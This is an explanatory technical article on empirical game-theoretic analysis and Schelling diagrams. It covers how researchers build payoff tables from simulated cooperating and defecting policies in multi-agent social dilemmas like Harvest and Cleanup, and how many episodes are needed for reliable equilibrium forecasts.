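# Schelling diagrams and empirical game-theoretic analysis for predicting multi-agent outcomes

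## Policies, payoffs and social dilemmas

Suppose five AI agents will share an orchard where apples regrow only near other apples that are still hanging, and each agent earns one point for every apple it picks. The agents' developers want to predict, before the agents train together, whether they will pick the orchard bare. Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) addresses such questions by simulation. An analyst runs a few ready-made ways of behaving together in different mixtures, records what each one earns, and treats the results as the payoffs of a small game. The analyst then uses game theory to predict the game's likely outcome. If the agents have only two ways of behaving to choose from, the analyst can plot the payoff from each against the number of other agents choosing the first. This plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

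The orchard stands in for common-pool resources in general. It is hard to keep anyone out of such a resource, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing pastures and geosynchronous orbit as examples. In economists' standard models, a user who takes one more unit keeps the whole gain and bears only a share of the damage to future regrowth, so self-interested users keep taking and may deplete the resource until it can't regrow. Yet human communities often manage such resources for the long run, so an analyst can't assume depletion. The standard models also leave out most of what might decide the outcome in a particular orchard, such as where the apples are and how fast they grow back. To include such details, Perolat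 and colleagues trained simulated agents together and observed what happened. EGTA is attractive because it might give an answer sooner.

### Games that change as the agents act

Researchers usually model settings like the orchard as Markov games. The state of the game (here, the position of every agent and every apple) changes from step to step depending on everyone's actions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by its players, its possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player that depends on the state and everyone's actions. Agents typically see only the part of the map around them.

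A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It assigns a probability to each action for each possible observation. In practice, a policy is usually a trained neural network or a prompted language model. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and an agent's co-players are all the other agents in the same episode.

An agent's return is the total reward it accumulates over an episode. Learning algorithms generally maximise a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is slightly below 1. Perolat and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an apple now, and one 500 steps away less than 1%. They measured returns as undiscounted totals, however, so a payoff table compiled from these totals can give late apples far more weight than the agents gave them while learning.

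Two Markov games recur in this literature. In Harvest, which Perolat and colleagues called the commons game, agents walk around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. Whether an apple reappears at an empty site depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is zero with no apples nearby, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with five or more. If the number of nearby apples stays constant, a site with five or more refills in about ten steps on average, and a site with only one refills in about a hundred. Once agents have eaten every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. An agent can preserve a patch by leaving the last few apples, but any other agent can eat them.

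Cleanup reverses the task. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a field of apples that depends on a separate body of water, an aquifer in this paper and a river in later accounts. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and past a certain level they stop appearing. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the water. Cleaning brings no direct reward, and the agent doing it is away from the apples while the others pick them.

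Hughes and colleagues class Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which cooperators must hold back from a rewarding action, and Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which cooperators must take an action that lowers their own reward. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which removes the target for 25 steps in Perolat and colleagues' game and fines it in Hughes and colleagues' games. This difference can change the answer to the orchard question, because an agent can't eat apples while it is out of the game. Both games are still in use, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds them with hidden rules that language-model agents have to discover as they play.

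### Greed and fear between two players

The conflict in Harvest and Cleanup is easier to see with two players who each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the conventional letters for the four possible payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if:

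- R > P, so that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so that a cooperator would rather face another cooperator than a defector;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting the other player or of falling victim to it;
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition covers two motives for defecting. The motive is greed if T > R, since defecting against a cooperator then yields a higher payoff than cooperating. It is fear if P > S, since the same is then true against a defector. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the combinations with three standard games. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

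| Prisoner's dilemma | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag hunt | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Predicting an outcome from these tables requires two concepts. A choice is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the co-players do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one choice for each player) in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines a profile's regret as the most any player could gain by such a change, so an equilibrium has zero regret.

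The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defection is dominant. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3. Mutual cooperation has a regret of 1 because either player could gain 1 by switching to defection.

Chicken has greed without fear. Mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so a player facing a defector does better to cooperate. The game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random and each cooperates with probability one half. Either choice then earns 2 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

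The stag hunt has only fear. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and so is mutual defection, and cooperating is the better bet only for a player who thinks the other will cooperate more than half the time. (Exactly half is an equilibrium too, but a precarious one, since any slight change in expectations tips both players one way or the other.)

These differences change what a forecaster should expect. If the orchard resembles a prisoner's dilemma, the forecaster should expect everyone to defect. If it resembles chicken, some agents should show restraint while others exploit them. If it resembles a stag hunt, the forecaster can't predict the outcome without knowing something about where the agents start. Hughes and colleagues extend greed and fear to larger groups. Greed is present if defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when enough of the others cooperate, and fear is present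 if it does so when few enough of them cooperate.

### A whole policy as one move

In principle, one could write Harvest as a payoff matrix, but it would need far more than two rows. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that every finite sequential game has an equivalent matrix, but an exponentially larger one. Perolat and colleagues' agents chose among eight actions at each of 1,000 steps. Even an agent that ignored everything it saw would have 8¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, roughly a 1 followed by 903 zeros, and each would need its own row. Plans that respond to what the agent sees are more numerous still.

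Leibo and colleagues stress another difficulty, which more computing power would not remove. In a long game, no single action amounts to cooperation or defection. Picking an apple is harmless in a dense patch but ruinous if it is the last one there. Cooperativeness is a property of the policy, and it comes in degrees. The players also don't commit simultaneously, since each can partly see what the other is starting to do and respond to it.

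EGTA deals with both difficulties by having each agent make one decision, at the start, about which policy to use for the whole episode. Suppose the orchard's developers have two policies. A cooperating policy stops picking in any patch that has become thin, and a defecting policy takes every apple it can reach. For each possible mixture of the two policies among the agents, the developers run many episodes and average the returns. The policies are frozen during these runs, meaning that they no longer learn. The averages make up the empirical payoff table, and the game in which choosing a policy is the only move is called the empirical game, or meta-game.

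If the five agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, so there are six profiles, from no cooperators to five. The simulator still runs the thousand steps, but the table records only their effect on returns. Dominance, equilibrium and regret apply to the six profiles much as they do to the matrices above.

An empirical game drastically simplifies the real one, and Wellman and colleagues say explicitly that it is a model that can differ from the real game. The simulator may be inaccurate, and the average payoffs have sampling error. The table also normally covers a small fraction of the policies that agents could use. At an equilibrium of the table, no agent would gain by switching to another policy in it, but an agent might gain a lot by switching to one the analyst left out. Very different games can also produce similar tables. Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's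 dilemmas in two games that differed in whether cooperation or defection was harder to learn, which the payoffs do not reflect.

### Where the method came from

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with an ice hockey player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to go without a helmet, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling treated this as one case of a general problem, an either-or choice in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each way, and drew the payoff for each choice as a curve. He mostly considered people in identical situations. He used the curves as illustrations and did not generate them with a simulator.

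The practice of estimating payoffs by simulation developed separately, among computer scientists working on automated markets. The earliest published example that Wellman and colleagues could find for their survey is in William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, which compared bidding strategies in an auction for forming supply chains. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, and their 2002 paper analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. According to the survey, Walsh and colleagues were the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated this way. The name comes from Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006), where "empirical" marked a contrast with the mostly deductive game theory of the time. Some researchers prefer "meta-game analysis", which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats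 as the same thing.

For the first decade of empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers used it mostly to study auctions and trading competitions. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind applied it to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn policies by trial and error. Leibo and colleagues estimated R, S, T and P for pairs of trained networks. A two-by-two matrix cannot represent larger groups, so Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams instead, as did Hughes and colleagues a year later for Cleanup and Harvest. Also in 2017, Lanctot and colleagues built the payoff table into the training procedure to guide the choice of new policies to train.

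### Forecasts and descriptions

This history does not show whether the method can predict anything. To answer the developers' question, an analyst has to commit to an outcome before joint training, in which several agents learn at once and each changes the conditions the others face. A forecast is a prediction made before joint training from the payoffs of frozen policies. The policies may have learned earlier, alone or in another group, as long as this group has not yet trained together.

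Much of the early work used the same diagrams for description. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for agents that had trained together for 500 and then 3,000 episodes. The diagrams show the incentives the agents faced at each stage and how those incentives changed. But the agents had already adapted to one another, so the diagrams are not evidence that the result could have been predicted. Leibo and colleagues came closer to a forecast. They filled in the payoff matrix by matching policies trained under different conditions, such as scarce or plentiful apples, against each other. Such a matrix could support a prediction about a new pair of learners, although they used it mainly to establish what kind of dilemma the game was.

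Strict timing matters in practice because agents that learn together can overfit to one another's policies and then do badly with unfamiliar partners, as Lanctot and colleagues found. Payoffs measured in one such group may therefore be a poor guide to payoffs in another. Forecasts, unlike descriptions, also risk being wrong if agents learn behaviour missing from the payoff table. For example, an analyst might find that taking every apple is dominant and predict a bare orchard. The agents might instead keep the orchard alive by firing their beams at each other until few of them are left to pick apples, a behaviour that neither policy in the table included.

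## Choosing the policies that stand for cooperation and defection

An empirical game can only predict a choice among the policies in its table, so a forecast depends heavily on which policies the analyst includes. Leibo and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a sequential social dilemma, which is a Markov game together with two sets of policies that don't overlap, one labelled cooperating and the other defecting. Policies drawn from the two sets must produce payoffs that meet the conditions for a social dilemma. By this definition, the orchard could be a prisoner's dilemma with one pair of policies and no dilemma with another.

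Researchers have obtained policies for the two sets in five main ways, which differ in how much training they need and how sure the analyst can be of what each policy does.

### Sorting trained agents by their behaviour

Leibo and colleagues worked with Gathering, a two-player game in which an apple reappears a fixed time after someone eats it, however many others are left. The players can't deplete this orchard, so defection has to mean something else. Each player can fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. The procedure they describe treats frequent firing as the mark of a defecting policy:

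1. Train pairs of agents in many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples reappear and how long a player stays out after two hits. (Leibo and colleagues trained for 40 million steps.)
2. Measure how aggressive each trained policy is. Count its beam shots and divide by the time during which both players were in the game, since a player has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out.
3. Choose two thresholds. A policy that fires less often than the lower one counts as cooperating, and a policy that fires more often than the upper one counts as defecting. Policies in between get no label.
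4. Draw one cooperating and one defecting policy for each player and play out the pairings. The returns are samples of R, S, T and P.
5. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.

With a single threshold, two nearly identical policies could get opposite labels, and a small error in measuring beam use could change a policy's label. Leaving a gap between two thresholds makes both problems less likely. But a wider gap excludes more of the moderate policies from the table, and agents in training may not end up at the extremes.

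In their experiment, Leibo and colleagues simplified step 3 by sorting policies according to the version of the game they had trained in. Training with scarce apples and long removals had produced agents that fired often, so policies from those versions became the defectors. Policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals became the cooperators. An agent from a version with scarce apples and long removals would still have counted as a defector even if it rarely fired.

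The main attraction of this approach is that agents learned to behave in both ways. The analyst has to choose a measure but doesn't have to know in advance what a good defecting policy looks like. However, a policy trained where apples are scarce may play poorly where they are plentiful, and its payoff there will partly reflect the unfamiliar surroundings. This could have affected Leibo and colleagues' estimates, because they used the same two sets of policies at every combination of apple supply and removal time they tested.

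### Giving agents different abilities

An analyst can avoid thresholds by controlling what agents are able to do. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that could fire the beam in Harvest with agents that could not, so they did not need to measure beam use to tell the two groups apart.

Like Schelling, they called the two choices "left" and "right", and they drew the same kind of diagram for fast and slow agents, for agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and for agents with larger and smaller networks. None of these is obviously a choice between cooperating and defecting, and an agent can't decide to have a larger network. A table of this sort fits a decision by the developers, such as whether to equip their agents with a beam, better than a decision by the agents.

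Taking away an ability can also change what else an agent learns. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, it learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

### Changing what agents are rewarded for

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of OpenSocialJax, rebuilds nine social dilemmas, including Cleanup and three versions of Harvest, to run quickly on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues trained agents on the same game under two reward schemes. Agents that all received a common reward, typically the group's total, supplied the cooperating policies, and agents that each received only the reward they earned themselves supplied the defecting ones. They then averaged the returns of each type over 30 episodes.

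This method works for any game, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which actions count as cooperative. Separate counts of behaviour suggest that the rewards had the intended effect. In Cleanup, agents with a common reward cleaned about 110 river tiles, compared with 9 for agents with individual rewards. On an open Harvest map, agents with a common reward left about 24 apples unpicked, while those with individual rewards left 1.

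A common reward does not guarantee competent cooperators, though. If every agent receives the same reward, each struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and an agent can idle while others work. In Cleanup, the average return was about 970 with a fully common reward, but about 1,780 when each agent valued a co-player's reward at half of its own. An analyst who took the cooperating policy from the agents with a fully common reward would underestimate what cooperation can achieve.

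Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. In their hunting game, catching a stag takes at least two agents, and an agent leaves the game after its first catch and gets no share of later ones. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward did worse than expected, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the agents putting off hunting until the last few steps and missing chances to hunt together.

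A further difficulty arises if the agents in the forecast will also learn from individual rewards, as in the orchard. To obtain a defecting policy this way, the developers would have to run much the same joint training whose result they want to predict. They could then observe what those agents did to the trees without needing the table. The table would still be useful for other questions, such as whether a single defector would gain by joining a group of cooperators.

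A bonus for one particular action is a narrower change. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) used this kind of bonus in a game where six players pair up to row boats across a river and reach apples. Two rowers who both paddle move the boat one square every three steps. A rower can also flail, which has only a 10% chance of moving the boat at each step and takes half a point from a partner who is paddling. The researchers trained "paddlers" with a bonus of 5 for paddling and a penalty of 5 for flailing, and "flailers" with the reverse. They checked that paddlers overwhelmingly paddled and flailers overwhelmingly flailed, then froze both.

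All other rewards were the same for the two types, so both had reason to learn how to reach a boat and collect apples. They are therefore less likely to differ in general competence than if their reward schemes had been entirely different. The size of the bonus may be a problem, because an agent that earns 5 points for a stroke may learn to favor rowing over finishing the race.

### Writing the policies by hand

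The analyst can also skip training and write each policy as a rule, as researchers did in the early studies of auctions. Kong and colleagues placed a learning agent in Cleanup with three scripted companions to see whether it would treat them differently: one always cleaned, one always went for apples, and one acted at random. An analyst could use the same scripts to fill in a payoff table. Scripts take almost no effort or computation to produce, and the analyst knows exactly what each policy does.

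However, agents in training may never behave like the script. An agent that always cleans never picks apples, so it gets almost no reward however many others cooperate. With this agent as the cooperator, the table would make cooperation look worthless regardless of the rest of the game. A script that cleaned until apples began to grow and then joined the harvest could lead to a very different forecast.

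A script may still approximate a defecting policy well. For OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues wrote a greedy script for Harvest that eats apples as soon as it can, and six of the eight language models they tested earned little more than the script did. For those six, the script might be a fair stand-in.

### Giving one language model two roles

A language model can play these games without further training, and an analyst can change its behaviour with a few sentences. To draw their own Schelling diagrams, Guo and colleagues had one model, GPT-6-Luna, play all five agents in OpenSocialJax's versions of Cleanup and Harvest. They gave each agent one of two roles in its system prompt, the fixed instructions the model received at every step.

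The cooperator's role begins, "You care about the whole group, not only about yourself." It adds that the agent is willing to give up some of its own apples and spend time on work that helps everyone, and that it cares more about the group's total than its own score. The defector's role is to care only about its own score, eat as many apples as it can, and disregard what the others eat. The prompts were otherwise identical. The game rewarded every agent for its own apples, whatever its role, and no agent knew the others' roles.

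These roles set goals but don't prescribe actions. Guo and colleagues did not forbid defectors to clean the river, and a selfish agent has good reason to clean if no apples are growing. A team of five defectors in their table may therefore clean when it suits them, whereas a team of five scripted apple-pickers never would. The prompted team is arguably the better model of selfish agents, but the role alone doesn't show how much a team cleaned, so the analyst has to measure it.

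Using one model for both roles also makes the two groups equally capable at the start. They may not stay equal in OpenSocialJax's Cleanup, where each agent has to learn, only from its own attempts, which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, so a cooperator that cleans more would get more practice.

The payoffs may also depend on how the roles are worded. "Work that helps everyone" is close to an instruction to clean, and Guo and colleagues report only one wording for each role, so it is hard to know how much the wording matters. An agent with neither role might behave like one of the two groups, or like neither. Prompted agents are also only partly frozen, since the model's weights stay fixed but each agent kept notes and carried them through five trials of up to 400 steps. The diagrams average over all five trials, so they mix an agent's first attempts with its behavior after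 four trials of experience.

### Differences in skill

However the analyst obtains the policies, the cooperator and defector labels can be wrong. One common error is to mistake a difference in skill for a difference in intent. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks learned to fire more. An agent may fire rarely only because it never learned to aim, and it would still be labeled a cooperator under the thresholds.

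Network size had the opposite effect in Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues' second game, where two wolves earn more by catching their prey together than alone. Hunting together takes more coordination, and agents with larger networks did it more often. A poor learner would therefore tend to look like a cooperator in Gathering and a defector in Wolfpack.

If one group of policies is better at the game, it will tend to earn more in every mixture. Defectors in a prisoner's dilemma also earn more in every mixture, so the payoff table can't distinguish skill from defection. Measuring each policy alone helps, since an agent without co-players has nobody to help or exploit. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small Harvest map and found that it harvested almost optimally, which gives a standard for comparison.

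However, solo returns can be a misleading measure of skill. A policy that takes every apple will also strip an orchard when it is alone there, and then get a low return even if it is good at picking apples. A better measure is how fast each policy picks apples while they are still plentiful. In Cleanup, the analyst can start the episode with a clean river so that a policy that never cleans has apples to pick.

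Comparing policies from several training seeds is also useful. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and runs that differ only in seed can produce agents of very different quality. If returns vary as much among cooperating policies from different seeds as they do between cooperators and defectors, the apparent difference between the two groups may be due to chance in training. Guo and colleagues' published SocialJax settings for Cleanup list one seed and a single network shared by all seven agents. A diagram made from such runs would compare one cooperating network with one defecting network, so it would be hard to tell how far the result applied to other networks.

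### Labels that misdescribe the effect on others

Calling a policy cooperative implies that it is good for the other agents, which is sometimes false. In Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, firing a beam at another agent takes it out of the game, which looks like defection but gives the trees time to recover. In their diagram for agents trained for 500 episodes, replacing a firing agent with a non-firing one lowered everyone else's returns, so "cooperator" would have been the wrong name for the non-firing agents. After 3,000 episodes the name would have been doubtful, because once more than five agents were non-firing, adding another helped the firing agents but hurt the other non-firing ones.

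The analyst can check the labels by holding the co-players' policies fixed, switching one agent from the defecting policy to the cooperating one, and measuring the change in the co-players' returns. If those returns fall, the labels are the wrong way round, at least for that mixture of co-player policies.

Counts of behaviour can mislead in the same way. SocialJax measures cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, which stays high if agents eat nothing. Agents trained to be as altruistic as possible left about 38 apples on the open map, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward, so they counted as more cooperative. But their return was only about 255, compared with roughly 420 for agents with a common reward.

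In Cleanup, the obvious measure of cooperation, how much each agent cleans, can't distinguish free-riding from division of labour. Kong and colleagues trained four agents that could give one another part of their rewards. One agent only cleaned, and the other three only picked apples. A threshold on cleaning would label the three pickers as defectors, but Kong and colleagues argue that they were not free-riders, because the group needed both jobs done and the pickers shared their rewards with the cleaner. This argument depends on the sharing, since the cleaner would otherwise have earned nothing.

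Guo and colleagues had no gifts to measure in OpenSocialJax, so they looked at the team's total cleaning. In most teams, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over successive trials. They interpreted this as specialisation if neither total cleaning nor returns fell, and as free-riding if both fell.

### Policies that change with their partners

Two policies with the same label may also fail to work together. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues saw two forms of cooperation. Some wolves found each other first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. A wolf that looks for its partner and a wolf that waits by the prey may take a long time to meet, so the payoff for mutual cooperation would depend on which two cooperators the analyst paired. A wide spread of returns within one cell of the table is a sign of this problem, which an analyst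 will miss by recording only the average.

The analyst can test whether policies have overfitted to their training partners by pairing policies from separate training runs and comparing their returns with those of policies that trained together. If the policies that trained together do much better, they have overfitted to one another, and the payoff table overstates what cooperation would earn in a new group. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues similarly tested their learning agents with paddlers and flailers that the agents had not met in training.

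Unfamiliar defectors can also change a cooperator's behaviour, making it either more restrained or less. SocialJax reports that cooperators on the open Harvest map tended to harvest less when a defector was present, because they had learned to leave more apples in each patch and the defector kept the patches below that level. In OpenSocialJax, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow when its co-players were copies of itself, but stopped doing so among four other models that ate everything. A payoff table with a single cooperating policy can represent only one of these reactions. If agents in training might show either, the analyst should enter the two reactions as separate policies and estimate payoffs for each.

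## Estimating the payoff table by simulation

Once the analyst has chosen the policies and frozen them, filling in the payoff table takes five steps:

1. List every profile that the agents could form.
2. Run many episodes of each profile with the full number of agents. If some starting positions are better than others, shuffle the policies among them.
3. In each episode, average the returns of all the agents that share a policy. This gives one observation per policy.
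4. Average the observations over episodes to get the entry for the table.
5. Attach a standard error to each entry, which is the standard deviation of its observations divided by the square root of their number.

Step 3 matters because chance events in an episode can affect every agent in it. The payoffs of three cooperators in one orchard are therefore not three independent observations, and counting them separately would make the standard errors too small.

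Returns alone also don't show what happened to the trees. Developers who want to predict depletion should record how many apples are left at the end of each episode. Otherwise they could correctly predict which policies the agents will use without knowing whether the orchard survives.

Finally, the analyst should keep track of any episodes left out of the averages. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds an empirical game with 13 language models as the policies, and omits 44 of 13,021 simulated games from the payoffs because one of the measures would have required dividing by zero. So few omissions can hardly change an average. But if a simulator tended to crash when the orchard was nearly bare, the remaining episodes would make defection look less harmful than it is.

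### Counts instead of identities

If each of n agents can use any policy in a set S, and the set contains |S| policies, there are |S|ⁿ profiles. Twelve agents with two policies can form 2¹² = 4,096 of them. But if the agents are interchangeable, the number of distinct profiles is only

(n + |S| − 1 choose n),

the number of ways to divide n identical agents among |S| policies. Twelve agents with two policies have 13 distinct profiles, one for each number of cooperators from zero to twelve. With four policies they have 455, compared with almost 17 million if identities mattered.

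Each row of a heuristic payoff table describes one profile, giving the number of agents using each policy and the average payoff to each policy. Walsh and colleagues introduced the table in a 2002 paper, and "heuristic" refers to the rule-of-thumb strategies they compared.

Wellman and colleagues give an example in which three bidders compete for three goods in successive auctions. Each bidder always offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of the goods it has already won. They simulated every distinct profile 10,000 times. Their table has ten rows, whereas a table that distinguished the bidders would need 27. Five of the rows are:

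| Bidders at 0.3 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff to each | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

A dash means that nobody in that profile bids that fraction. A bidder that changes its strategy also changes the profile, so its gain or loss is the difference between its payoffs in two rows. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 (first row). If one of them switches to 0.5, it earns 44.2 (second row), and if it switches to 0.7, it earns 28.9 (third row). Neither switch raises its payoff, so the first row is an equilibrium of this table.

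Agents that are not interchangeable, such as buyers and sellers, need a separate set of counts for each role.

### A constructed example

With only two policies, the whole table fits into two short lists. Let C(x) be an agent's average return if it cooperates, and D(x) its average return if it defects, when x of its co-players cooperate. The payoffs below, for the orchard with five agents, are invented for illustration and do not come from a simulation.

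| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return, C(x) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Defector's return, D(x) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The six profiles together supply all ten entries. For example, episodes with three cooperators and two defectors supply C(2), because each cooperator has two cooperating co-players, and D(3), because each defector has three.

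An agent choosing between the policies should compare C(x) with D(x) for the same x. In this example, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating when two co-players cooperate, and cooperating yields 1 more when three do. Any forecast for this orchard will depend on that reversal, so the analyst needs enough episodes to get the sign of each difference right.

### How many episodes are enough

Suppose that the observations for each entry have a standard deviation of 4. With m episodes per entry, the standard error of the difference C(x) − D(x) is

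√(4²/m + 4²/m) = 4√(2/m).

Three episodes per entry give a standard error of about 3.3, which is far too large to determine the sign of a gap of 1. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimated gap will have the wrong sign about 38% of the time. Thirty episodes, the number Guo and colleagues averaged over in SocialJax, would still leave a standard error of about 1 in this orchard, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in six. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 128 episodes per entry, or 768 across the six profiles. The estimate then has the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

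Some entries need fewer episodes. When no co-player cooperates, the payoff from defecting is 3 higher than from cooperating, and 15 episodes per entry are enough to make that gap two standard errors wide. A sensible plan is to run a moderate number of episodes for every entry, then add more where the gap is small relative to its standard error. The analyst should fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the sign of the gap looks clear makes mistakes more likely.

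The analyst can also remove some of the noise from the payoff estimates. Wellman and colleagues describe a trading competition in which software agents acted as computer manufacturers. One simulated game took seven hours of processor time, and returns depended heavily on consumer demand, which varied from game to game. The researchers estimated how payoffs rose with demand and used the known distribution of demand to correct for games where it was unusually high or low. This reduced the simulation they needed by up to half. Statisticians call a quantity like demand a control variate. In an orchard with a random layout, the starting number of apples could serve as one.

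### More episodes or more training runs

Running more episodes reduces only the error that varies from episode to episode. Error from differences between training seeds remains, because those differences affect all of a network's episodes in the same way.

Suppose the analyst trains r networks of each type and runs m episodes with each. Let σ be the standard deviation between episodes and τ the standard deviation between the networks' true average returns. The standard error of an entry is then about

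√(τ²/r + σ²/(rm)).

Suppose σ is still 4 and τ is 2. A single network that plays 128 episodes gives a standard error of about 2.0, while splitting the same 128 episodes evenly among eight networks reduces it to about 0.8. With one network, the standard error stays above 2 even after a million episodes. The standard error from step 5 would not include this error, because it measures only the variation between episodes.

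This matters if the developers want a forecast about agents that have yet to train, since nobody knows which networks the training will produce. If they plan to deploy the networks in the table, other training runs are irrelevant. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which studies pricing algorithms, includes several pretrained strategies from a larger set in its empirical games and averages their payoffs over repeated runs from different starting states. With prompted language models, the analyst can similarly write several versions of the prompt for each role.

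### What the statistical guarantees cover

A standard error describes one entry, but an equilibrium depends on many. In a large table, a few entries are likely to be far off by chance even if each is individually reliable. The published guarantees for empirical games therefore limit the largest error in the table. If every entry is within ε of the true average payoff in the simulator, the table is a uniform ε-approximation of the game.

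Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved that if every entry in the estimated table is within ε of the true payoff, an equilibrium of the table has a regret of at most 2ε in the true game. At that equilibrium, no agent gains by switching policies according to the table. But the true payoff of the new policy could be up to ε higher than its entry, and that of the current policy up to ε lower, so the true gain from switching is at most 2ε. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) states that the limit becomes 2ε + γ for a profile with a regret of γ in the table.

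A forecaster also needs to know whether relying on the table could mean missing a real equilibrium. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) showed that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, every real equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the table. A forecaster who lists all profiles with a regret up to 2ε will therefore include every real equilibrium, though some listed profiles may have a real regret as high as 4ε.

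The number of episodes needed for a given ε depends on what the analyst is prepared to assume. One formula, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires only that returns have a known range:

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Here K is the number of entries, c is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and δ is the acceptable probability that at least one entry is off by more than ε. In the constructed orchard, an ε of 0.5 keeps a gap of 1 from changing sign. If an agent can pick from 0 to 30 apples and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 10,800 episodes per entry.

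Wellman and colleagues give another formula, from Bennett's inequality, which also uses the largest variance v of any entry:

m ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

With a variance of 16, the requirement falls to about 1,000 episodes. This is still eight times the 128 calculated above, because the formula limits the errors in all ten entries at once and doesn't assume the errors are roughly normal.

Published tables often fall short of such requirements. Tuyls and colleagues examined a game between three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, using between 63 and 133 games for each pair. They could guarantee with 78% confidence that ε was below 0.15. With an error of that size, a player at the equilibrium, where both players use the strongest version, might still raise its chance of winning by up to 30 percentage points by switching to another version. In a simplified poker game with payoffs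 between −13 and 13, they had 100 samples for each combination of strategies. For an ε of 0.05, the formula guaranteed a confidence of only about one in a hundred million, and 95% confidence would have required about 886,000 samples.

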